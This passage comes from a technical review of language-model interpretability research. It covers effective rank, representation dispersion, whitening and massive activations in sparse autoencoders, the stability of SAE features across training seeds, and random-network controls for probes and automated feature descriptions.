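The first and third rows have opposite signs before the controls, so high effective rank would look good to a researcher who examined the output matrix and bad to one who examined the hidden states. After the controls, none of the four correlations is statistically significant. In a second analysis, Kulkarni and colleagues report a correlation of −0.26 for the output matrix, which is still weak. Adding the matrix's effective rank to a formula that already used model size, computing power and training text did not improve predictions of the loss.

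These controls cannot prove that effective rank has no influence. If larger batches raise effective rank and the higher rank then lowers the loss, controlling for batch size would remove this real effect along with any spurious one. Kulkarni and colleagues describe their evidence as observational. After controls, the correlation was stronger in the largest models, at −0.48, so effective rank may matter more at larger sizes, but this estimate uses only 18 models and several control variables.

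Very low effective rank was a useful warning in one situation. Some of the smallest models had low effective rank but predicted text well, and their predictions became much worse after Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the models' weights to fewer bits, a common way to save memory. For larger models, the relation was inconsistent.

### Pythia-14M and a model that didn't decline

Earlier researchers had attributed the decline of small Pythia models near the end of training to low effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by training an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that each layer ran its attention and feed-forward steps in sequence, whereas Pythia runs them in parallel.

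Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training just as the effective rank of its output matrix dropped sharply. The OLMo-style model showed neither change. Kulkarni and colleagues then trained another version on less text with a batch size of 32. Its effective rank fell much lower, but gradually, and its loss never worsened, so low effective rank is not enough to make the loss rise.

Kulkarni and colleagues leave open the possibility that a sudden drop might still matter in a way that a gradual one doesn't. They suspect that Pythia's side-by-side arrangement contributes to the problem. They also found that the largest singular value of Pythia-14M's output matrix was much higher than in their own versions, so the decline may have more to do with a few very large weights than with the number of directions in use.

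### From the output matrix to hidden states

Most of these results concern learned weights, and they transfer only partly to hidden states. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the final layer's hidden states for the last token of each text. Their effective rank was higher than the output matrix's and varied much less between models. Batch size, which strongly affected the output matrix's effective rank, hardly changed that of the hidden states, but strong weight decay raised it.

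There is little reason to expect the two effective ranks to match. Each training update changes the output matrix directly according to the model's prediction errors, whereas the hidden states also depend on the input text and all earlier layers. Similarly, a high mean cosine between rows of the output matrix did not imply a high mean cosine between hidden states. Researchers who substitute one measurement for the other may therefore attribute a property of the weights to the hidden states. Kulkarni and colleagues did not measure the middle layers, where most of the patterns in intrinsic dimension and compression occur.

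### The case for dispersion

Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about geometric measures in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*. They define dispersion as the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the hidden states of different texts. They sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens by how well a model predicted them, then divided them into groups. The better the model predicted the passages in a group, the more dispersed their final hidden states tended to be. This held across several model families, and in Llama 3.2 1B the relation was stronger in deeper layers.

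Dispersion also rose with accuracy on two collections of exam questions. For each Llama model, Li, Livescu and colleagues assembled sets of 100 questions, of which the model had answered anywhere from 0% to 100% correctly. Each comparison used a single model, so differences in batch size or weight decay cannot explain the result. But the questions a model answers correctly may cover a wider range of subjects, which could by itself raise dispersion. Matching the sets by subject and length would test this.

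To compare models, Li, Livescu and colleagues switched to the output matrix. They measured the distances from the rows for digits to one another and to the rows for everyday words. Ranking nine Qwen models by the sum of these distances gave the same order as ranking them by their scores on a mathematics test. However, the models differed in size, and some had extra mathematics training, which could have both spread out the digits and improved the scores. Kulkarni and colleagues found little relation between mean cosine and loss after controlling for training settings. Their measure covers the whole vocabulary, so a relation could still exist for digits or other specialised words.

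The strongest evidence for dispersion comes from changing it during training. Li, Livescu and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes hidden states apart. After 1,000 steps on Wikipedia text at one learning rate, this lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model from 111.3 to 108.2. When they trained on both Wikipedia and Python code and pushed the two kinds of text apart, perplexity fell from 171.7 to 158.8 on Wikipedia and from 23.8 to 22.3 on code. But these runs were very short, and halving the learning rate without the extra term helped far more, lowering the Wikipedia-only perplexity from 111.3 to 83.0.

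Higher dispersion also doesn't mean that recognisable groups become easier to tell apart. Li, Livescu and colleagues collected 500 groups of similar passages, where the passages in each group all lead up to the same ten-word phrase. During training, distances grew both between and within groups. This would help a probe tell the groups apart only if the distances between groups grew relative to those within them.

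### Same predictions, different effective rank

A short calculation shows how effective rank can change without any change in what a model has learned. Let W be the output matrix and h the final hidden state, measured after the last normalisation step. The model scores the possible next tokens by computing Wh. For any invertible matrix A,

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah).

Replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ leaves every prediction the same. As with whitening, a linear probe can still recover the same properties, but the effective ranks can change greatly. Suppose the hidden states and the output matrix both fill 100 directions equally. If A stretches one direction by a factor of 1,000, the effective rank of the hidden states falls from 100 to about 2, while that of the output matrix falls only to about 99.

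Many transformers allow a version of this exchange because their last normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Increasing that weight and shrinking the corresponding column of W by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged. Weight decay penalises large weights, so the penalty differs between the two versions, and a training setting can favour one effective rank over another even when the predictions are identical. The 108 models surely differ in more than this, and equal losses don't prove that two models have learned the same things. Still, an unexplained difference in effective rank between models with different training is not evidence of a difference in knowledge.

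None of these studies measures whether people can understand how the models work. Loss, accuracy and memorisation describe performance, and the step at which an ability appears describes timing. Billa's probes test only whether the right answer can be decoded.

Researchers could test whether effective rank affects legibility by training models of the same size on the same text, with several random initializations for each setting. They could raise effective rank with larger batches in one set of models and stronger weight decay in another, then apply the same probes and SAEs to both sets.

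## Activation geometry and the features sparse autoencoders find

Researchers can change the effective rank of a model's hidden states by rescaling them, without retraining the model. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) whitened hidden states and then trained SAEs on them. Whitening equalises variance across directions, which maximises effective rank. Because the model is unchanged, any difference in what the SAEs find must come from how they respond to the shape of their input.

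### Why correlated inputs make training harder

Suppose two independent quantities z₁ and z₂, each close to zero most of the time, add up along two unknown directions to give the data:

y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂.

An SAE has to recover a₁ and a₂ from y alone. Its training objective penalises total activation, on the assumption that the correct directions give the sparsest activations. But if the data vary very little along some direction, activations along it are small, whatever they represent. The penalty is low for small activations as well as sparse ones, so it can favour the wrong directions.

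Sarawatula and Klindt simulated this case with 10,000 points and tried about a million pairs of candidate directions. The pairs with the sparsest readings were largely the ones closest to the true directions after whitening, but not before. Whitening puts the directions of uncorrelated quantities at right angles, so only the correct rotation is left to find. This argument holds exactly only if there are no more features than coordinates. SAEs usually look for many more, such as 16,384 in a space of 768 dimensions, and those cannot all be at right angles. The simulation is therefore a reason to try whitening on real hidden states, but it doesn't guarantee that whitening will help.

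In the real experiment, the SAE receives the coordinates

zₖ = eₖ·(h − m) / √λₖ,

where m is the average hidden state, eₖ is the k-th principal direction and λₖ is the variance along it. A small constant added to λₖ prevents division by almost zero. Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening on the SAE's output before measuring the reconstruction error, so the error refers to the original hidden states.

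### Better probing, worse reconstruction

They used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 directions. They trained ReLU SAEs, which penalise activations, at three penalty strengths, and TopK SAEs, which keep only the 80 or 160 largest activations for each token. This gives 20 settings, each with and without whitening. They scored the results on five metrics from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs.

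| SAEBench metric | What a high score means | ReLU, before and after whitening | TopK, before and after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score | The model still predicts well when the reconstruction replaces the hidden state | 0.980, 0.954 | 0.990, 0.968 |
| Explained variance | The reconstruction is close to the hidden state | 0.813, 0.772 | 0.837, 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | A single SAE feature is enough to read a labelled property | 0.757, 0.812 | 0.754, 0.809 |
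| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting 20 features removes an unwanted cue, such as gender when classifying professions | 0.176, 0.271 | 0.311, 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting 20 features tied to one class harms the probe for that class and few others | 0.021, 0.098 | 0.141, 0.152 |

Both reconstruction metrics got worse for both types of SAE. The cross-entropy score's distance from a perfect 1 more than doubled for ReLU SAEs and tripled for TopK SAEs, though the absolute drop was small. Sparse probing improved by about 5.5 percentage points for both. The last two metrics improved significantly only for ReLU SAEs, and whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below unwhitened TopK SAEs on them. Sarawatula and Klindt list a 372% increase in targeted probe perturbation among their main results, but the starting score was only 0.021.

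These last two metrics involve deleting SAE features and scoring probes rather than the model's own output. They measure how cleanly the SAE separates one property from another, but don't show whether the model uses either property.

### The same information at maximum effective rank

A linear probe can read exactly the same properties before and after whitening, provided that no λₖ is zero. Since h = m + Σ √λₖ zₖ eₖ, any probe score can be rewritten in the new coordinates:

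w·h + b = Σ √λₖ (w·eₖ) zₖ + (w·m + b).

After whitening, a probe gives each token the same score as before if its weight along each principal direction is multiplied by √λₖ and its offset is adjusted. On the data used to compute the whitening, however, the effective rank of the centred hidden states rises to 768 in Pythia-160M or 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, whatever it was at the start. Stretching the whitened data along one direction can then bring the effective rank close to 1. The same linearly decodable content is therefore compatible with almost any effective rank.

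The result assumes a probe with no penalty on large weights. If a property lies along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, the probe needs a weight 100 times larger than it would along a direction with a standard deviation of 1. A penalty on squared weights would then be 10,000 times larger. Real probes often have such a penalty, or too few training examples to find low-variance directions, so whitening can change their accuracy.

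Sparse probing improved even though the information stayed the same, because the probe can use only one SAE feature and its score depends on whether a single direction represents the property. The SAEs trained on whitened inputs can also be applied to the original hidden states. Merging the whitening matrix into the encoder and its inverse into the decoder gives an ordinary SAE on unwhitened inputs, except that its dictionary directions may not have the conventional length. In principle, standard training could have found nearly the same features, but whitening made them easier to find. The experiment is therefore not evidence that models with a higher effective rank contain more describable structure.

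### How the top direction inflates explained variance

The fall in explained variance is hard to interpret, because explained variance itself depends on the shape of the cloud. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in whose middle layers the first principal component holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w₁ is this share, which is the top-direction share of the centred hidden states, then

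total unexplained = w₁ × (unexplained along the first component) + (1 − w₁) × (unexplained elsewhere).

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total understates the error in the other components by a factor of about 1/(1 − w₁). In Qwen2.5 7B this factor is roughly 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. In a set of publicly released SAEs for Qwen models, the factor was between 92 and 220 in the layers tested. It fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan removed the longest 0.8% of token vectors.

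In this case, a geometric statistic predicts an SAE's evaluation score to within a fraction of a percent. But the prediction follows from how the score adds up variance, and researchers can use it only to correct the score.

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened hidden states from Qwen2.5 7B. The total error rose to 2.4 times its usual value, while the error outside the first component fell by 39%. Whitening made the SAE worse at reconstructing the first component, which dominates the score, but better at reconstructing the rest combined. The same may have happened in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, but Sarawatula and Klindt didn't score the first component separately.

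### Dimension, curvature and dictionary size

SAEs also reconstruct some layers much better than others. To find out whether the shape of the hidden states explains this, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 publicly released SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They left out the longest and shortest 5% of hidden states, so massive activations had little influence on the geometry. For each layer they computed four quantities:

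- **Intrinsic dimension**, from the two-nearest-neighbour method.
- **Multi-scale curvature.** For each point, they fit a flat subspace to its 30 nearest neighbours and measure the share of variance that lies outside it. They repeat this with 200 neighbours, and the increase is the curvature. On a flat sheet the two shares are about equal, but a curved sheet bends away from the subspace as the neighbourhood grows.
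- **Tangent variation**, which is how much these flat subspaces change orientation between neighbouring points. It runs from 0 if they coincide to 1 if they are at right angles.
- **Heterogeneity**, which is how much the estimate of intrinsic dimension varies within a small neighbourhood.

The link to SAEs goes through a scaling law that researchers at OpenAI had fitted at one layer of GPT-4. With n directions in the dictionary and k active features per token, the reconstruction error is

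L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The exponent α sets how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and B is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. Most Gemma layers have SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate B, so Zaher and colleagues set it to zero and estimate α from the slope between the sizes. Quadrupling the dictionary cuts the error by 27% when α is 0.23 and by 15% when α is 0.12. They then predict each layer's α, for SAEs with 50 active features per token, from a weighted sum of the layer's geometric quantities.

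Multi-scale curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in α between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Layers with higher curvature tended to have lower α. As with intrinsic dimension and probe accuracy, depth could produce this match, since α changes so gradually that its correlation between adjacent layers is at least 0.96. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out one continuous block of a quarter of the layers at a time and dropped the layers next to it from the training data. In the scores below, 1 is a perfect prediction, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average.

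| Predictor of α | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five functions of depth | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Tangent variation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and multi-scale curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Geometric measures predict α in held-out layers clearly better than a function of depth does, but the comparison favours them. They are measured at those layers, while the function of depth has to extrapolate to them. Anything else measured there, such as effective rank or the average length of the hidden states, would have the same advantage, but the comparison didn't include these. When a flexible function of depth is fitted to all the layers, geometry doesn't help predict the remaining variation in α. More encouragingly, a curvature formula fitted to one of the two models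 predicted α in the other with a score of at least 0.92, though both models belong to the same family and their SAEs come from the same project.

Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, varying the surfaces' dimension and curvature independently to separate their effects. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in α and curvature explained 9%. For the error left at the largest dictionary size, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension 23%.

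Curvature probably predicts α in Gemma mainly because higher curvature goes with a higher error floor. A high floor makes the error curve look flatter, so leaving the floor out of the fit underestimates α. In the three Gemma 2 2B layers with SAEs of enough sizes to fit both α and the floor, α was between 0.38 and 0.40 when the fit included a floor. Without a floor, α fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose.

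### What reconstruction error leaves out

Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature creates this floor because a few active directions span only a flat space, and a curved surface bends out of that space. This mismatch affects any dictionary that people can train. An unlimited dictionary could avoid it by including one direction for every hidden state, so that a single active feature would reconstruct each token perfectly.

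Such a dictionary would also be useless for describing the model, since each feature would stand for a single token in a single context. So low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the features have accurate descriptions. But descriptions of an SAE's features cannot cover whatever its reconstruction omits, so high error limits how much of a layer they can describe. The geometry in *The Geometric Wall* helps to predict how much of a layer an SAE of a given size will miss. Zaher and colleagues did not test whether people can describe what the SAE captures, and in the whitening experiment, sparse probing improved even though reconstruction got worse.

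Errors are also hard to compare between layers because each token's error is divided by the squared length of its hidden state, not by the state's squared distance from the average. A layer with a long average vector therefore gets a lower error even if its SAE captures the differences between tokens no better. This hardly affects α, which depends on the ratio of errors at two dictionary sizes in the same layer, but it affects comparisons of the floors.

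### A different seed, different features

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same hidden states equally well and have different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the output of a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%, and when they compared nine of these, about 35% of features appeared in just one.

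Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity to the feature paired with it in the other SAE was only about 0.1. Features that appeared in more SAEs had better descriptions on average. Still, a feature with an accurate description can be missing from the next training run, so no single dictionary contains every feature that could be described.

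Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which don't recur individually from one SAE to another are concentrated in subspaces that do recur. Suppose one SAE represents a three-dimensional subspace with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same subspace, but no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so all six features would count as unshared. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones respond mostly to rare surface forms.

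The features ranked most important can be an exception. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and three Pythia models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features typically had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

They trace this to the first principal component. Let v be its direction and u any direction at right angles to it. A TopK SAE can reconstruct v with one feature along v, or with the pair

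(v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2,

whose u components cancel. Each training run can settle on a different u. Deleting one of the pair leaves the other's u component uncancelled, which disturbs the model and makes the deleted feature look important. ReLU SAEs largely avoid this, because the pair needs √2 times as much total activation as the single feature, and their training penalises activation. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the shared proportion of the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

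In the models whose top features had been unusually unstable, removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the proportion of the top 50 features shared across seeds, from between 4% and 39.5% to at least 73%. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, although it changes the SAE's input and not the model. But the shared proportion of the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the top-direction share helps explain which features look important but leaves most seed dependence unexplained.

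The effects on legibility were mixed. Descriptions of the top features became more accurate in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and the three Pythia models tested, but less accurate in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The performance of probes using 20 SAE features changed by less than one percentage point on average. Delisle and Tan also edited five of the top 50 features in Pythia-1.4B to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". This never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 32% of the time when they kept the same SAE and excluded features aligned with the first component.

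### Crowded features recur more often

The geometry of an SAE's dictionary is separate from that of the hidden states. For a given text, the hidden states depend only on the model, but the dictionary also depends on the SAE's size, sparsity and seed. Two SAEs trained on the same layer can therefore have dictionaries with different geometries, even though their input has a single effective rank.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the dictionary's geometry to predict which features would recur, without training a second SAE. A feature's crowding is the average cosine between its direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

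crowding(i) = (1/10) Σ dᵢ·dⱼ, summed over the ten nearest dⱼ.

They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 features and a different seed. A feature was stable if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs, and unstable if it had no match in either. They excluded features that matched in only one other SAE and features that were rarely active.

With 64 active features per token, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Activation frequency, an earlier predictor, ranked such pairs correctly 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that combined crowding, frequency and four other statistics that are quick to compute reached 87%. Crowding was the best single predictor, but a feature's contribution to reconstruction was almost as good, at 80%, and the five statistics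 other than crowding together reached 84%.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. An isolated direction seemed like one that every SAE would have to find, while a crowded region seemed to leave room for many alternatives. A dull explanation for the result is that a crowded region offers many directions, so one of them is likely to pass the threshold by luck. They tested this in two ways:

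- They rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. No feature then reached a cosine of 0.7, and crowding could not predict which features came closest.
- They compared when matched features were active. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost none. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

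The second test is more convincing because it doesn't rely on the cosines that define both crowding and stability. It suggests that the SAEs did find the same features. Lim and colleagues propose that crowded regions represent important concepts, and that every training run devotes many directions to them, but they did not check this by describing the features in those regions.

The classifier also carried over to other models. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 82% on Pythia-410M, one point below a classifier trained on that model's own features. On GPT-2 it scored 41%, worse than guessing, until the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. It then scored 77%, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on GPT-2's features.

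Every SAE in the comparison saw the same text in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match. Stability also doesn't meet the strictest grade of legibility, since two SAEs can find the same feature even if the model never uses it. Stability depends heavily on the SAE's settings. With 64 active features per token, 64% of all features were stable, but with 256 only 3.4% were. Many features at the 256 setting were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. The hidden states came from the same layer of the same model in both cases, so no statistic of their shape, including effective rank, could have predicted the difference.

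## Random networks as a control

Researchers can judge whether a geometric statistic tracks legibility only if their measure of legibility works. One way to check the measure is to apply it to something that lacks the structure of interest by construction, such as a network with random weights. If the random network scores as high as a trained one, the score isn't evidence of anything the trained network learned.

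### Patterns along random directions

Before SAEs, researchers often interpreted single coordinates of the hidden states, called neurons, by reading the texts where their values were highest. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this practice in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they kept the final hidden state of a special token that BERT uses to represent the whole text. They then ranked the sentences along a chosen direction and looked for a pattern in the top ten.

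Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning, but that meaning changed with the collection of sentences. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with dates, and in the novels they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To see how readily people find patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed the sets of sentences for neurons with sets for random directions and random sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets.

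The low rate for random sets means that the annotators were not simply imagining the other patterns. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours furthest along the same direction differ between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing descriptions on several collections because a description can fit the top examples perfectly and still tell us little about the direction.

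### Descriptions of features in random transformers

Language models now write and score most descriptions of SAE features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the scores depend on the underlying model having learned anything. Their paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

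- the model at step 0, before any training
- the trained model with Gaussian noise in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained input and output embeddings left intact
- the trained model with fresh Gaussian noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs

The last version is a control that should score at chance, because a word has no consistent representation in it.

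For each SAE, they sampled 100 features. Llama 3.1 70B was given the passages where a feature was most active and generated a description of it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and predicted from the description whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

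In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction scores followed the same pattern, with the randomised networks generally closer to the trained one than to the noise control.

### Single words and broader concepts

The features themselves still differed. One feature in layer 20 of a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the feature responds only to that token.

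To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues computed how a feature's total activation divides among distinct tokens in its top passages. If pₜ is the share that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks. It tended to be lower in the randomised networks, whose features did not become more complex in later layers.

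Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens, giving them high entropy, and still had accurate descriptions. High entropy alone is not enough, since the noise control had it in every layer but its descriptions hardly worked. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and entropy would miss some learned features. A feature for "bank" in the sense of a riverside would have an entropy of 0 even though it depends on context.

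### Does structure from the text count?

A high score in a random network can be correct. A person can name a feature that responds to "Stark" and predict where it will be active in new text, so the feature meets the definition of describable structure. Such a feature can exist in a random network because a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and random weights preserve much of that regularity.

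Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose an input x is the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D, so that x = Dz and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, and an SAE could in principle recover them.

Transformers also apply nonlinear steps, which can create sparse structure of their own. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed structured data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the outputs. Before passing through the network, the structured data was much easier than the noise to reconstruct from a few features, but afterwards it was only slightly easier. Some of what an SAE finds in a random network may therefore come from the architecture rather than the text. But the architecture can't explain the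 accurate descriptions, because the noise control used the same architecture and its descriptions were near chance.

Description scores are thus a defensible measure of whether people can describe a feature, but not of whether the model learned it. This makes them a poor standard for judging geometric statistics, because a score that barely changes between trained and random networks can hardly track a statistic that does change. Intrinsic dimension, for example, peaks in the middle layers of trained models but not of untrained ones.

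### Random dictionaries on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their three baselines restrict what the SAE can learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights keep their random starting values, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
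- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table shows results averaged over three seeds for SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active per token. The probes predict a property such as sentiment or programming language from one or five SAE features.

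| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

For causal editing, Korznikov and colleagues copy selected feature activations from one name to another, say from Tokyo to Paris. A clean edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

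They conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline does as well on the other test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, though the differences were often small.

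An edit that did nothing would get a causal editing score of 0.5, the average of 0 for never changing the target attribute and 1 for always preserving the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the test cannot distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there.

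The soft-frozen decoder did edit as well as the fully trained SAE, but it is less random than it sounds. If r is a direction's starting value and u is any direction at right angles to it, the constraint allows

d = 0.8r + 0.6u.

This direction has a cosine of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can align the dictionary with useful directions much more closely than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction will almost certainly not reach a cosine of 0.8 with any given true feature. That is correct if true features point in arbitrary directions, but an SAE may not need such close alignment to edit the model.

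Descriptions of the soft-frozen SAE's features predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE. But the encoder determines when a feature is active, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was trained freely. With the encoder frozen, which is the more relevant test, only about 30% of features had descriptions with more than 70% accuracy. Description scores therefore depend on what the SAE has learned, though only weakly on what the model has learned.

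How well an SAE reconstructs its data is a poor guide to whether it finds the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions active far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most frequently active.

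### Control tasks for probes

A probe is also a trained network, so its success may reflect what the probe has memorised. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. In a control task for parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. No rule connects the labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang compare the two accuracies:

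selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% when each word gets the same random label every time it appears, its selectivity is only 5 points. The 95% is weak evidence that the hidden states group words by part of speech, because the probe could have memorised most of the answers. This check is stricter than giving every example its own random label, which no probe could predict on new text.

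Control tasks change the labels but not the model, so they don't show what the model's training contributed. A probe can also identify the word from a random network's hidden states, and the word alone often settles the part of speech. This is consistent with Billa's observation that some probes succeed on models with random weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a similar case from work by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers that read chess games. Probes on a random transformer scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because the right to castle correlates with the move number and the notation. Researchers therefore need to run the same probe on a randomised network and report the difference.

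### Keeping the spectrum and losing the text

For statistics based on singular values, a short calculation can replace the experiment. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix of hidden states as

X = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the cloud's main directions, and S contains the singular values. Row i of U gives token i's position along each direction, divided by that direction's singular value. Only U links particular tokens to particular positions.

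Now replace U with a random matrix Q of the same size, whose columns also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The scrambled matrix is X′ = Q S Vᵀ, and

X′ᵀX′ = V S QᵀQ S Vᵀ = V S² Vᵀ = XᵀX.

The singular values are identical, and so are the top-direction share, the stable rank and both versions of effective rank. If the original hidden states are centred, choosing a Q whose columns each sum to zero keeps the new hidden states centred. The covariance matrix, participation ratio and IsoScore then stay the same as well.

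A probe on the scrambled matrix can't do better than guessing on held-out tokens, because Q was drawn independently of the text. Its training accuracy can still be high, as with any linear probe that has nearly as many coordinates as examples.

Scrambling replaces U, which destroys the clusters, curved surfaces and sparse features that shuffling the rows would preserve. After a shuffle, an SAE could still find the same dictionary, because the points haven't moved. When there are many more tokens than coordinates, the scrambled rows closely resemble Gaussian noise with the original covariance. A statistic computed from the covariance matrix alone cannot distinguish a trained model's hidden states from such noise.

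Scrambling can change the mean cosine. If all the hidden states are the same vector, their mean cosine is 1. After scrambling, they lie on the same line but point either way at random, so the mean cosine is about 0, while the top-direction share is still 1. Scrambling can also change intrinsic dimension, which depends on distances between neighbours. Neither measures legibility, though, because shuffling the rows leaves both unchanged.

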